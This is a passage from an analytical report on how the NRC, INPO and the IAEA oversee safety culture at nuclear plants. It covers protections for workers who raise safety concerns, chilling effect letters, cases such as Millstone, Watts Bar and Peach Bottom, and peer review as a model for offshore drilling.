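The reviewers wanted the NRC to be able to assess culture while a plant was still in Column 2. They were worried about a 2015 change that raised the number of White results needed to reach Column 3. Since then, two sites had stayed in Column 2 with enough White results to have reached Column 3 under the old rule. Both also had an unusually high number of human performance findings. One was Grand Gulf, where inspectors had recorded concerns about culture as early as 2016. It had three White results in four years before a Yellow one moved it to Column 3. The reviewers thought an earlier assessment might have prevented some of this.

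Felts (2023), in *Dispositioning of Safety Culture Program Effectiveness Review Recommendations*, rejected the idea on behalf of the division that runs the ROP. He argued that in 2015 the NRC had deliberately raised the threshold for all its stronger responses, including those on culture. Column 2 inspectors also already checked whether the licensee had considered the traits in its analysis, and they still do. But they are checking the licensee's own reasoning, and a licensee with a weak culture may be bad at recognising that weakness. This objection has become stronger since the NRC decided in 2026 that White results alone would never put a plant in Column 3.

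Felts also turned down routine culture assessments of every plant every two or three years, because they appeared to conflict with the commissioners' 2004 decision. The time required would have been a poor reason to refuse. The reviewers estimated that each assessment would take 60 to 80 hours, or 20 to 40 hours a year. That is 1 to 2 per cent of the baseline inspection time that a typical two-reactor site received before the 2026 cuts.

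He accepted three milder proposals. Inspectors would get better training in safety culture. NRC managers would raise with the licensee any cultural concerns from their quarterly reviews, including at plants in Columns 1 and 2. The NRC would also widen procedure 93100, which inspectors use when workers seem afraid to raise concerns, to cover every safety culture trait. An inspection team that came across a cultural problem could then ask the regional administrator for a closer look. In its July slides on the review, the NRC (2023) listed written comments only from the Nuclear Energy Institute and a power company, Florida Power & Light.

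The wider procedure would have been the most useful of the three for catching a decline early. In a draft, *Safety Culture/Safety-Conscious Work Environment Issue of Concern Followup*, NRC staff proposed focus groups of 8 to 12 randomly chosen workers and a total sample of 10 to 20 per cent of each work group. The threshold for using the procedure was fairly high. When a routine inspection found a problem, the procedure applied only if the licensee had missed the problem and the inspectors doubted the licensee's remedies.

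Felts had aimed to finish the revisions by the end of 2023. The NRC added guidance on safety culture concerns to its quarterly reviews in October 2024. But in autumn 2026 it still listed the July 2021 version of procedure 93100 as current, so it had apparently not issued the wider version.

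## Workers' freedom to raise safety concerns

Procedure 93100 covers only one trait, the environment for raising concerns. The NRC calls it a "safety conscious work environment" when staff feel free to report safety problems to their managers or the NRC without fear of retaliation. McKenna describes this trait as the only part of safety culture tied to a regulation, which is nearly right, but the quality-assurance rules overlap with another trait.

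One likely reason for this special treatment is that retaliation is much easier to prove than a poor attitude, since it involves a victim, a date and a manager who made the decision. Another is that the NRC needs workers' reports, because a few resident inspectors cannot see everything that hundreds of workers see. The NRC has also spent fewer hours inspecting each plant since 2026. In a post reproduced by Michele Kearney's Nuclear Wire (2016), the NRC called workers' ability to raise concerns an important supplement to its inspections.

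### The ban on retaliation

Congress banned retaliation against nuclear workers in a law that now forms the U.S. Code's *Employee protection* section. The NRC has its own version for reactors, a regulation known as 10 CFR 50.7, in the NRC's *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities* (2026). It applies to licensees, applicants for licences, and their contractors and subcontractors. None of them may dismiss workers, or worsen their pay or conditions, for any of these activities:

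- telling the employer or the NRC about a possible violation
- refusing to do something illegal after pointing out that it is illegal
- asking the NRC to act against the employer
- testifying to the NRC, Congress or another official body

Employers also may not use a contract or legal settlement to discourage workers from going to the NRC. They can still discipline a worker who has raised a concern, but only for some other reason. A case can therefore depend on the manager's motive, which is harder to prove than the discipline itself.

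If a company breaks the rule, the NRC can fine it or suspend or revoke its licence. The NRC says its authority is limited to action against the employer, so it cannot get the worker's job back. For a personal remedy, the worker has to file a complaint with the Department of Labor within 180 days. The department can order the employer to reinstate the worker and to pay lost wages and damages. A worker can use both routes at once.

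The rule bans retaliation, but workers can be afraid even if nobody has retaliated against them. The NRC's *Policy Statement for Nuclear Employees Raising Safety Concerns Without Fear of Retaliation* (1996) tries to address this by setting the expectation that workers "are free, and feel free" to raise concerns. Like the 2011 statement on safety culture, it creates no new requirements. It suggests that licensees train their supervisors and give workers a way to report problems outside the chain of command, such as an ombudsman or an employee concerns program. These measures are optional, partly because a licensee with only a few employees may not need a separate program.

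Commenters on a 1995 draft of the statement objected that a passage about workers' duty to inform their employer would discourage people from going to the NRC. The NRC removed the passage but still expects workers normally to tell their employer first or at the same time. It argues that the licensee knows the plant best and can fix a problem fastest. That reasoning applies better to a leaking valve than to a concern about the supervisor who would receive the report.

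### From an allegation to a penalty

Workers can take a concern to any NRC employee, including a resident inspector, or call a hotline, according to ISHN's *Defining a safety conscious work environment*. The NRC calls such a report an allegation until someone has established whether it is true. The NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* counts 261 allegations in 2024, down from 268 in 2023. Retaliation was among the most common subjects.

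When a worker alleges retaliation, NRC staff first check whether the facts support a reasonable inference that it occurred. Suppose an electrician reports a falsified test in March and loses her job in April. She has to give facts indicating that she raised a safety concern, that her employer then acted against her, that the people who did so knew about the concern, and that the concern was at least part of their reason. In 2024, 41 per cent of retaliation complaints about reactors met this standard.

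The NRC then offers mediation or an investigation, which can take up to a year. By 30 April 2025 it had not substantiated any of the retaliation complaints from 2024, although most of those that warranted investigation were still open. It had closed 26 per cent of the complaints that passed the initial test, and in 83 per cent of these the worker had withdrawn the complaint before the NRC decided whether the employer had broken the rule. Some of these workers may have reached private settlements, and others may have given up.

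Other allegations are about a whole group being afraid to raise concerns. In these cases, the NRC wants to find out whether people have stopped reporting problems. An internal panel called an Allegation Review Board can recommend an inspection under procedure 93100, but the head of the regional office has to approve the inspection.

The inspectors read the last 18 months of allegations, internal complaints and entries in the corrective action program. They look for hostile responses to reports and conditions that might discourage reporting, such as heavy overtime, schedule pressure and a backlog of repairs. They then interview the workers involved, their managers, the head of the employee concerns program and some randomly chosen colleagues. The NRC gives inspectors sample questions about particular incidents, such as whether anyone has received a negative response after reporting a problem.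 This is better than asking people whether they feel free to speak, since frightened workers have a reason to say yes.

If inspectors find that fear of retaliation extends beyond one person, for example to a shift crew or a department, the NRC calls it a chilled work environment and may send the licensee a chilling effect letter. The letter is not a penalty, and the NRC can write to a licensee about such fear without proving a violation. In October 2000, it finished an investigation at the University of Missouri's research reactor. It identified no specific violation of its requirements but confirmed that staff were reluctant to raise safety concerns with managers for fear of retaliation, so it wrote to ask what the facility was doing about this.

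When the NRC establishes retaliation, it can fine the company, act against the managers responsible, and issue orders, including confirmatory orders. *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes a 1998 case in which a supervisor at the South Texas Project plant retaliated against four workers. The NRC ordered the owner to assess the plant's safety culture periodically and to consider employees' views in their supervisors' annual appraisals. No general NRC rule requires owners to take either of these steps.

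### A separate test for cross-cutting issues

A chilling effect letter also counts in the NRC's twice-yearly search for cross-cutting themes. Here the NRC does not need a long count of findings, only one of the following:

- a finding that inspectors have assigned to this area, if the effect reached more than one person
- a chilling effect letter that the NRC sent during the period or has not yet closed
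- a serious enforcement action, or a confirmatory order, over discrimination against a worker

The NRC looks back over 18 months instead of 12, because a decline in people's willingness to raise concerns takes time to show and to correct. For the same reason, it opens a cross-cutting issue only after the theme has appeared in four consecutive assessments, rather than three. The regional office can wait longer if the licensee is making enough progress. It can also drop the theme early if it decides the problem no longer reflects how the plant is run.

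The assessments are six months apart and each covers 18 months, so any single event falls within three of them. One finding or one fine therefore cannot open an issue on its own. The NRC needs either a second event or a chilling effect letter that stays open. This prevents it from treating one old incident as a current problem, but it also means that at least a year and a half passes between the first theme and the issue. The NRC can use its other powers in the meantime, as it did in the two best-known cases.

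### Millstone

The Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut had three reactors in the mid-1990s. The licence for Unit 1 required the operators to let used fuel cool for 150 hours after a shutdown before moving it from the reactor into the storage pool. They often moved it sooner, and they routinely moved all the fuel at once, which put more heat into the pool than its cooling system was designed to remove. These were among many unresolved safety problems, and by early 1996 all three reactors had shut down.

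The owner, Northeast Utilities, investigated, as did an independent contractor and the NRC. According to Lochbaum, they found that the problems had built up because workers feared that managers would retaliate if they reported them. The NRC fined the company for individual acts of retaliation. In 1996 it also ordered the company to hire an independent firm to oversee the employee concerns program. Workers had little reason to trust a complaints office run by the company that had punished their colleagues, and the order addressed this problem. Trust was slow to return. In 1997, 11 per cent of the workforce said they knew of co-workers who would not take a concern to the program.

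The NRC also imposed a $2.1 million fine, then a record, for the accumulated safety problems. The shutdown cost the company far more. Unit 2 stayed shut for more than three years and Unit 3 for more than two, and Unit 1 never restarted. Repairs and lost revenue nearly bankrupted Northeast Utilities. Losses on this scale would give any owner a strong financial reason to listen to its workers, whatever the size of the NRC's fines.

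Protecting workers who raise concerns does little for safety if nobody acts on what they report. Going to the NRC might not have helped Millstone's workers much, since Lochbaum writes that the agency knew about the refuelling practices and tolerated them until its own inspector general identified the violations. At Davis-Besse, the company failed to act on what workers reported.

### Watts Bar

Several licensed control room operators at the Watts Bar nuclear plant in Tennessee, owned by the federal Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), told the NRC that management was basing decisions on the schedule rather than on safety. Intimidating these operators is especially dangerous because they control the reactor and may have to shut it down at short notice.

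The NRC sent TVA a chilling effect letter in March 2016, asking for a plan to improve the work environment and a public meeting to discuss the plan and how the NRC would check the results. TVA replied in April that it had replaced several senior managers and changed some of its procedures and how it communicated with staff.

In July 2017 the NRC also issued a confirmatory order to TVA, after identifying apparent failures to carry out a 2009 order that had settled complaints of retaliation. In November 2020 it proposed a fine of $903,471 for violations connected with the startup of a Watts Bar reactor in November 2015, including giving the NRC inaccurate information about the startup. The NRC had sent the letter within about four months of the startup, but took five years to propose the fine. By then, many of the people involved had probably moved on, so the letter seems more useful for changing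 how a control room works. But the 2009 order had not prevented the trouble at Watts Bar, which suggests that a company can agree to a list of actions without its managers changing how they treat people.

It is hard to tell whether the operators' position has improved since. According to the NRC, workers and other on-site sources made 11 allegations about Watts Bar in 2023, five in 2024 and three in 2025. NucNet reported that both reactors were in Column 2 for 2025 because of problems of low safety significance, which may have nothing to do with fear of raising concerns.

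### What silence means

The fall in allegations at Watts Bar could mean that workers are happier, or that they have stopped expecting the NRC to help. At Susquehanna in Pennsylvania, a fall in allegations was not proof of recovery. Workers there complained of a chilled environment in 2006, and allegations fell in 2007 but rose sharply in 2008. In January 2009 the NRC warned the owner that the plant might have a chilled work environment.

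A large number of allegations is easier to interpret. The NRC treats many reports from on-site sources as a possible sign that workers do not trust their managers. The NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received* shows four allegations from all outside sources at the Saint Lucie plant in Florida in 2023, 21 in 2024 and three in 2025. The NRC confirmed that the plant's operations department had a chilled work environment. Workers at Saint Lucie still trusted the NRC enough to contact it, and the count would be low at a plant where people were too afraid to do so.

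Asking workers directly helps, but no one has established how much fear of retaliation is normal. In 2010, nearly 25 per cent of the workers the NRC interviewed at San Onofre thought managers would retaliate against people who took safety concerns to the agency. At Davis-Besse in 2003, 7 per cent said they could not raise concerns without fear of retaliation. Lochbaum compares these figures with one for the NRC's own staff, 13 per cent of whom said in 2015 that they could not report a suspected violation of the law without fear of reprisal. The comparison is rough because the questions differed, but it suggests some fear exists even in organisations that regard themselves as healthy.

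Ordinary inspections add very little. In the 15 years to 2021, inspectors assigned only three findings to this area, at Peach Bottom in 2007, Watts Bar in 2016 and Wolf Creek in 2017. During the same period the NRC intervened over workers' fears at Susquehanna, San Onofre and Palisades without any such finding. The inspection method probably explains much of this, because inspectors start with a failure and look for its main cause, whereas fear mostly keeps workers from reporting problems. The NRC therefore relies mainly on workers who are willing to complain, so it will tend to miss the plants where fear is worst.

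The legal remedies also come late. A worker has to lose something before the ban on retaliation applies, and may then wait a year for an investigation. The NRC conceded in 1996 that its policy would not necessarily protect workers from retaliation or remove all the personal burden of seeking a remedy. It suggested, but did not require, that companies keep paying workers who allege retaliation until their cases are resolved. This would remove much of the immediate harm and show other workers that a complaint would not cost them their income.

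Yet Lochbaum, usually a severe critic of the NRC, judged its interventions at troubled plants "both successful and sustainable". He based this on later problems at several of these plants, which he attributed to causes such as poor maintenance and faulty equipment rather than a poor safety culture. But poor maintenance can itself be a sign of poor safety culture, which weakens this evidence. The interviews at San Onofre also cast some doubt on his judgment, because they took place two years after the NRC's 2008 order on the plant's safety culture.

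McKenna describes a more encouraging case at an unnamed plant. The NRC asked the licensee to investigate a possible problem in its radiation protection department, and the licensee found that staff there were afraid to raise concerns. It acted quickly, and when inspectors returned under procedure 93100, they found that the fear had gone. The department's performance had not yet declined. This is one example, chosen by reviewers who wanted the NRC to use the procedure more widely, and they give no figures for how workers' answers changed. But the problem was confined to one department and the licensee accepted that it existed, which probably made it much easier to fix than the trouble at Millstone, where three reactors had already shut down.

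## INPO's confidential reviews by industry peers

The NRC looks closely at a plant's culture only after performance has slipped or workers have complained. INPO, the operators' own body, routinely examines the culture of every plant. Operators accept this partly because INPO keeps its reports and grades from the public.

### From the site visit to the chief executive

INPO described its work in a January 2025 document, which the NRC published in 2026. INPO teams visit each plant about every two years, alternating between a full review and a smaller visit. A full review usually involves 18 to 25 people and also meets the requirements of the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which the industry set up after Chernobyl. Reviewers cover subjects such as maintenance, radiation protection and training, and consider safety culture throughout. They watch operators handle simulated emergencies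 and, where they can, observe the plant while it is shut down for refuelling.

INPO has about 305 permanent staff, and operators lend it more people for 18 to 24 months at a time. It also expected to borrow about 650 people for short assignments in 2025. The person reviewing a plant's maintenance may therefore work in maintenance at another company, which makes the criticism harder to dismiss and lets the reviewer bring ideas back to their own company.

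The presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling. According to its *Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, 2011), a review at that time took five or six weeks. The team spent two weeks analysing the plant's data and two weeks on site, then wrote its report and went over it with INPO's president. INPO did not write its reports as checklists, because it did not want plants to tick boxes.

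The plant has to respond to each weakness in the report, and INPO later checks whether the remedy worked. At the end of the visit, the team discusses safety culture with the company's chief executive. It often adds subjective comments, which INPO describes as intuitive and intends as early warnings. For example, a team might find every procedure in order but notice that engineers stop talking when the plant manager walks in. An NRC inspector would struggle to turn that into a finding, but an INPO team can mention it without proving it, because no legal penalty follows.

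INPO also reviews each company's head office every six years. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, said the NRC doesn't typically look at corporate performance (Gallier (2026), in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*). The head-office reviews are a useful addition to the NRC's oversight because some of the causes of Pilgrim's decline lay at Entergy's corporate level.

Between visits, INPO staff monitor each plant's data and place the plant in a category that determines how much attention it gets. According to Gallier, just under 70 per cent of plants were in the category that gets the least attention in January 2026, and INPO wanted 90 per cent there by 2030. The target is slightly awkward because INPO itself decides which plants belong in that category.

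INPO has also reduced its visits to good plants. In 2010, it sent a team of about 20 to every site every two years. Since 2021, it has sent only four people on the smaller visits, with more for plants that are doing badly. INPO says that performance has improved and that it wanted to reduce the burden on strong plants, which is also the NRC's argument for cutting its inspections in 2026. Both now spend less time at good plants and depend more on the data those plants supply.

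### Grades, peers and premiums

INPO began giving chief executives an overall judgement of their plants in 1983 and later turned it into a numerical grade, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). A grade of 1 means the plant is excellent, and a 5 means its margin of safety is substantially smaller than it should be.

*Changing Business as Usual* describes how INPO used these grades in 2010. Each year, its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 nuclear utilities in a private room and showed them the grade of every site. About 40 per cent of sites had a 1, most of the rest had a 2, and 10 to 15 per cent (about seven to ten of the 66 sites) had a 3 or 4. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it at the meeting. At dinner, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1. INPO had not given a 5, which would trigger a shutdown, since the late 1980s.

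Executives had to attend the meeting on plant evaluations, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). One of them, Michael Morris of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was happening at his company's two nuclear units in Michigan but knew less about two of its coal-fired units in Ohio. INPO evidently had his attention, though this doesn't show whether it improved his plants.

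The grades also affect insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer for the utilities, covers damage to plants and the cost of replacing lost power. It charges less for sites with top INPO grades. A company that left INPO would have to show NEIL that it had equivalent oversight, and the oil spill commission expected NEIL's board to quickly discuss dropping the company's cover. The risk of losing property insurance is probably a stronger incentive than the discount.

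However, this insurance mainly protects the owner's investment. In 1991, the companies that insured plants against claims from the public did not receive INPO's reports (GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991)). A poor INPO grade could therefore raise the premiums on the owner's investment without directly raising those for liability insurance.

If a company ignores INPO, INPO's chief executive first contacts the company's chief executive. INPO can then go to the company's board or call the company before INPO's board, and finally suspend its membership. As of 2007, INPO had never suspended a member. But its president told the oil spill commission that during its first 15 years, INPO persuaded some companies to shut down plants or delay starting them until they had resolved particular safety problems (World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety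 culture*).

### What the NRC can see

INPO tries to help the NRC without becoming part of it. The two have a memorandum of agreement, and the version in force in 2023 dated from December 2022, according to the NRC's Keith Miller in his summary of a meeting they held about training that year. Under the agreement, the NRC gets some of INPO's operating data and can watch some reviews if the company consents. If an INPO team discovers a breach that the company must report to the NRC, INPO has to make sure somebody reports it.

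The rules for reading INPO's reports have been more restrictive. In 1990, after a congressional committee complained that NRC staff had not reviewed certain INPO reports before licensing the Seabrook plant, the NRC required its resident inspectors to read the reports on their plants. But the inspectors could not take copies or use the reports as a basis for regulatory action. An inspector who read that a plant's managers were complacent therefore had to find independent evidence before the NRC could act.

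INPO has more direct influence over training. A board of five, with no more than two members from utilities, decides whether to accredit each plant's training programmes. The NRC accepts this accreditation as a way of meeting its training rule, so a private body comes close to deciding whether a company complies with the law.

Plants also monitor their own safety culture through panels that follow NEI 09-07, a Nuclear Energy Institute guideline. Tom Houghton described these panels to the NRC's commissioners in 2011. If three departments each record two complaints about rushed briefings, for example, the site's panel may notice a problem that no single department would see.

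The panel sees far more of the plant than a team that visits every two years. But its members work for the leaders who receive the report, so they may hesitate to say that those leaders are the problem. An INPO team, which reports to the chief executive, is in a better position to say so.

### Hostages of each other

*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) offers the best-known explanation of why nuclear companies would pay others to criticise them. Joseph Rees, a scholar of regulation, based the book on well over one hundred interviews. He argues that after Three Mile Island, nuclear operators realised that an accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. Even the safest company could lose its investment because of an accident at the worst one, so every company had a reason to police the others.

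Shared danger alone would not have been enough, because each company would still prefer the others to spend money on safety while it saved its own. INPO's private grades help because they show chief executives which of their peers are putting them at risk. An executive with a bad grade is then failing colleagues as well as falling short of a standard. Rees calls the result communitarian regulation, meaning that the industry behaves like a community with its own standards of responsible conduct.

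This explanation fits how the chief executives' meeting works. But the industry created INPO when it feared much stricter government regulation, and every American nuclear operator has belonged to INPO since it began, so there are no similar non-members to compare them with. That makes it hard to separate the effect of peer pressure from that of a more demanding NRC.

### Peach Bottom

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where control room operators slept on duty, became a symbol of INPO's power. The case is also a good test of Rees's argument, because both INPO and the NRC pressured the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric.

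In December 1984, INPO's reviewers found "clear evidence of declining performance" at Peach Bottom and described the problems as longstanding, according to the *Peach Bottom chronology* compiled by TMIA, a group that campaigns on nuclear safety. The following year, an NRC inspector saw an operator dozing at the controls. INPO thought the company's response was inadequate, so it arranged more inspections, met the company's officials and sent letters about its concerns.

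The NRC ordered the plant to shut down in March 1987. *Changing Business as Usual* credits INPO's concerns with prompting the order. Philadelphia Electric then gave the NRC a plan for restarting the plant, and a panel of industry figures that INPO convened condemned the plan as seriously flawed. INPO criticised the company's management so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

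The case shows that experienced reviewers can recognise a decline well before a regulator acts on it, but it gives much less reason for confidence in private pressure alone. INPO pressed Philadelphia Electric for more than two years while the plant kept running. The leadership changed only after the NRC had shut the plant, when the company needed permission to restart it and was losing money with every month of delay.

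INPO's reviewers could still say openly that this company's leaders were the problem, which the NRC probably could not have done because it has generally avoided judging how companies are managed. The reviewers were executives from other utilities who knew the business, and nobody could accuse them of being hostile to nuclear power.

### When peer review is likely to work

INPO's history, including Peach Bottom, suggests that its model depends on four conditions: a serious failure by one member harms them all, members compete little with one another, a strong regulator backs INPO, and poor performance costs members money.

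The case for a strong regulator is the clearest, because there are examples of what happens without one. In 2004, the Securities and Exchange Commission let large American investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The commission's chairman ended the programme in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed". The financial crisis showed that the banks' fates were linked, but this did not lead them to restrain one another.

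Coal ash is an even closer comparison because it involved electric utilities. They opposed binding rules on the ash from their power stations and adopted a voluntary plan instead, and the federal environmental regulator stepped back from regulating it. In 2008, a dam in Tennessee failed and released more than a billion gallons of coal ash. The dam belonged to the Tennessee Valley Authority, which also runs nuclear plants and belongs to INPO, so its reactors were subject to demanding peer review while its ash was under a much weaker arrangement.

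Competition matters because peer reviewers have to see how a company works, including its mistakes. Many utilities sell power in separate areas, so they lose little by telling one another about a faulty pump. INPO adds some protection by forbidding members to use its information for competitive advantage and by not sharing data about power markets. Utilities have kept sharing information even though some now compete.

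New reactor companies will test this condition more severely, because they compete on the design of the reactor itself. Place told Gallier that these companies want to protect their intellectual property and that INPO is preparing confidentiality agreements with some of them. INPO has had little contact with some others, especially developers of very small reactors. It tells newcomers that a serious event at any plant would hurt the whole industry. This is true, but a start-up that may run out of money next year has less reason to care than a utility that expects to run its reactors for decades.

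The NRC may also be getting weaker. Place said that INPO's cooperation with the NRC had not changed since President Trump's orders of May 2025, but he said this before the NRC cut its inspection hours. INPO may not be able to make up for these cuts, because the Peach Bottom case suggests that it has less influence when the NRC is less likely to act.

### Secrecy, dependence and Davis-Besse

The most common objection to INPO is its secrecy. INPO officials told GAO that people would be less candid if outsiders could read the reports, that a company facing public criticism would become defensive and aim only to meet the legal requirements, and that publishing the reports would turn INPO into a regulator. These arguments are reasonable for the detailed reports, which rely on frank conversations with staff. They are weaker for the grades, since INPO could publish a number without revealing who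 said what, although companies would then have more reason to dispute their grades.

Secrecy can also reduce what the public learns from the government. GAO found that in about 12 cases over two years, the NRC had decided not to publish a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. One case involved relief valves that had caused problems at three plants. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices regardless of what INPO had sent out.

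The NRC made ten special inspections of plant management in 1981, then cut back to between three and six a year because INPO was doing similar reviews. NRC staff thought INPO's reviews were more thorough, so safety may not have suffered. But the change replaced some inspections by a public body with reviews the public could not read. GAO found no evidence that the NRC was still relying on INPO this way by 1991.

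Another objection is that INPO depends on the companies it judges. Their chief executives sit on its board and approve its budget of about $110 million, which comes mainly from members' dues. Reviewers on loan from other plants may also go easy on a plant whose staff could later review theirs. INPO replies that its board expects it to be demanding and that an advisory council of outsiders reviews its work. It also does not lobby for nuclear power. Rees gives a better answer, which is that members pay for INPO because lenient reviews would leave them exposed to one another's accidents.

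That answer works less well when the whole industry shares a mistaken belief, as it did about boric acid deposits before 2002. INPO was sending teams to American plants roughly every two years, so several had probably visited Davis-Besse while the acid was eating into the lid, but they did not prevent the damage. Reviewers from other plants can easily spot a company that falls below normal practice, but they are less likely to question the practice itself.

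INPO's role in the Davis-Besse case is also hard to judge because its reviews are confidential. Its teams may have missed the signs, which would suggest that INPO needed better reviewers. Or they may have raised concerns that the company ignored, which would suggest that INPO needed more power.

In response, INPO told every plant in 2002 to discuss the case with all its managers and supervisors, to assess its own respect for nuclear safety periodically, and to resolve any abnormal condition that staff could not readily explain. By 2007, according to INPO, every plant had followed these recommendations and INPO's teams had checked the results. INPO also began special reviews of leaks and boric acid corrosion in 2003. A private body can spread such a lesson quickly, while a new regulation might take years, but INPO learned this one from the same near miss as everyone else.

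Some critics think INPO asks for too much. Jack Devanney, who writes about nuclear power, calls it a paperwork-obsessed monopoly controlled by large utilities, which have little interest in welcoming new competitors. He objects that it considers only safety, not the cost of electricity. INPO's budget is a little over $1 million a year per American reactor, which is small compared with what a reactor earns, although meeting INPO's standards must cost plants more. The concern about new competitors is more serious, because a company that cannot get affordable insurance without INPO's approval effectively has to join.

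American reactors became much more reliable between the early 1980s and 2007. In the early 1980s, a typical reactor produced 63 per cent of its maximum output and had six automatic shutdowns a year. By 2007, the median output was above 91 per cent and most plants had no automatic shutdowns in a year. INPO very likely deserves some of the credit, but so do better equipment, the NRC and owners' financial incentive to keep their reactors running.

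### An INPO for offshore oil

On 20 April 2010, a well that the Deepwater Horizon rig was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico blew out. The explosion killed 11 workers, and the oil spill was the largest ever in American waters. William Reilly, who co-chaired the presidential commission on the disaster, told an interviewer he wanted the oil industry to have a body like INPO "very strongly backed by a regulatory authority" (reported in Insurance Journal, *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety*, 2010). The commission considered having this body give its evaluations to insurers and government regulators.

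The oil industry met some of the conditions that helped INPO work. It could easily afford peer review, and it needed the government's permission to drill in federal waters. The spill had also shown that one company's accident could hurt the others, since the government halted deepwater drilling for several months.

But companies drilling in the Gulf had a weaker sense of a common fate than nuclear utilities did. *Changing Business as Usual* lists 79 accidents between 1996 and 2009 in which companies lost control of a well there. The list includes more than 40 companies, whereas INPO had only 26 utilities to bring together. None of these accidents had stopped the industry from expanding, so a company could reasonably have concluded that its competitors' failures were not its problem.

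Responsibility was more divided on the Deepwater Horizon than it is at a nuclear plant. BP was in charge of the well, but Transocean owned the rig and employed nine of the men who died, and Halliburton supplied the cement. A peer review of BP alone would have missed much of what went wrong. Contractors also do important work at nuclear plants, but one licensee is responsible for the site for decades.

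Transocean had arranged a study of safety culture on the rig about five weeks before the explosion. The reviewers thought the rig was relatively strong in many respects, but 46 per cent of the crew members surveyed felt that some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. No outside body had the job of asking Transocean's chief executive about this figure. An oil industry equivalent of INPO might have done so, though that might not have prevented the accident.

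The American Petroleum Institute (API) was both the industry's main standard-setter and its chief lobbyist. Industry officials told the commission that API's safety standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost every company could already meet. API had also resisted a rule requiring every company to have a complete safety management system. The government finally announced that rule in September 2010. The commission concluded that API's lobbying compromised its ability to set reliable standards. INPO avoided this conflict by leaving lobbying to others.

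Regulation seemed to matter as well. From 2004 to 2009, the rate of on-the-job deaths per hour worked was more than four times as high in American waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. The commission took this as evidence that the difference came from culture and regulation rather than from drilling itself.

In 2011 the oil industry founded the Center for Offshore Safety, but placed it within the American Petroleum Institute. The center shares lessons, writes guidance and accredits the auditors who check companies' safety management systems. It did not copy the parts of INPO that put the most pressure on executives, such as graded reviews that affect the cost of insurance.

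The government copied the NRC more closely. In May 2013, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, the new offshore regulator, issued a safety culture policy statement with nine characteristics. Most of them closely match the NRC's traits, although a "questioning attitude" became an "inquiring attitude". Like the NRC's statement, it is not enforceable. The bureau also had no counterpart to the NRC's resident inspectors, whose inspections give nuclear companies a practical reason to pay attention to the NRC's description of a good culture.

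The National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, reviewed the results in *Strengthening the Safety Culture of the Offshore Oil and Gas Industry* (2016) and found uneven progress in an industry still divided among large and small operators, contractors and subcontractors. They also thought the Center for Offshore Safety should be independent of API. The presidential commission had warned five years earlier that API's lobbying conflicted with its work on safety.

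## The IAEA's standards and countries that make safety culture a legal duty

The American offshore regulator followed the NRC in asking for a good safety culture without requiring one. Some other countries put safety culture into their laws or licences, and many of them start from IAEA standards.

### What the IAEA requires

The main standard is the IAEA's *Leadership and Management for Safety* (2016), usually called GSR Part 2. It uses "shall" where the NRC uses "should". It requires everyone in a nuclear organisation, from senior managers down, to foster a strong safety culture. Senior managers must also have the culture assessed regularly, both by their own people and by outsiders.

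The IAEA cannot enforce its safety culture standards. They bind only its own operations and the projects it helps countries with, unless a government adopts them in national law or a regulator writes them into licences. A 2014 European Union directive similarly obliges member states to require both operators and regulators to promote an effective safety culture.

A company can meet a duty like this with fairly little effort by adopting a policy, commissioning a survey and filing the results, so much depends on what the regulator looks at afterwards. The IAEA's *Regulatory Oversight of Safety Culture in Nuclear Installations* (2013) offers advice on this, based partly on projects in Bulgaria and Romania that involved 30 experts from 17 countries.

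The IAEA advises regulators to set and enforce a few general requirements, but not to "regulate safety culture as a whole" or to declare a culture good or bad. It worries that detailed rules would weaken the licensee's own sense of responsibility. It also argues that checking compliance reveals only artefacts, the most visible of Schein's three levels of culture, so it recommends combining several of the six approaches in the table.

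| Approach | Accuracy of the resulting picture | Regulator's effort |
|---|---|---|
| Review the licensee's self-assessment | Medium | Low |
| Review an assessment by an outside organisation | Medium | Low |
| Discuss culture with the licensee's senior managers | Limited | Medium |
| Study the culture on site | Realistic, but only for one moment | High |
| Inspect the management system | Medium, or lower if inspectors check only formalities | Low |
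| Collect signs of culture during ordinary inspections | Medium, if staff analyse the trends properly | Medium |

These ratings are expert judgements and come with no data. If they are right, the NRC uses a method of medium accuracy at most plants and reserves the most accurate one for plants already in trouble. The ratings for the first two approaches also assume that the regulator's reviewers are highly skilled. An unskilled reviewer might have accepted the flattering survey at the NIST reactor.

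The IAEA illustrates its advice with an example in which an inspector watches a training course at a plant. Trainees complain that they have no printed materials, and the trainer says the printer is broken. The inspector then reads that the plant has cut its training budget by 20 per cent, but the director produces minutes showing that managers studied the cut and that it affected only logistics.

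The inspector next reviews recent events and finds two in which the operators who made mistakes were overdue for refresher training in radiation protection. The delay did not directly cause either event. Interviews show that the training staff are overloaded. Two colleagues have retired and not been replaced, absence is high, and the staff have new courses to write and new quality assurance procedures to follow. Finally, the inspector finds that the regulator had criticised the quality of training in an earlier report, and that the plant had introduced the new procedures in response.

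The regulator's own criticism had therefore added to the overload. An inspector who looked no further than the broken printer would have had nothing to report. The plant had responded to the earlier criticism, so an inspector who checked only for a response would have been satisfied.

The IAEA also reviews plants when governments invite it. An Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) of specialists from several countries spends about three weeks at a plant, and the visit can include an independent safety culture assessment. The team makes recommendations, and reviewers normally return about 18 months later to check progress. A government that expects an embarrassing result can choose not to invite a team, so the plants that most need a review may be less likely to get one.

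### Canada, Finland and Britain

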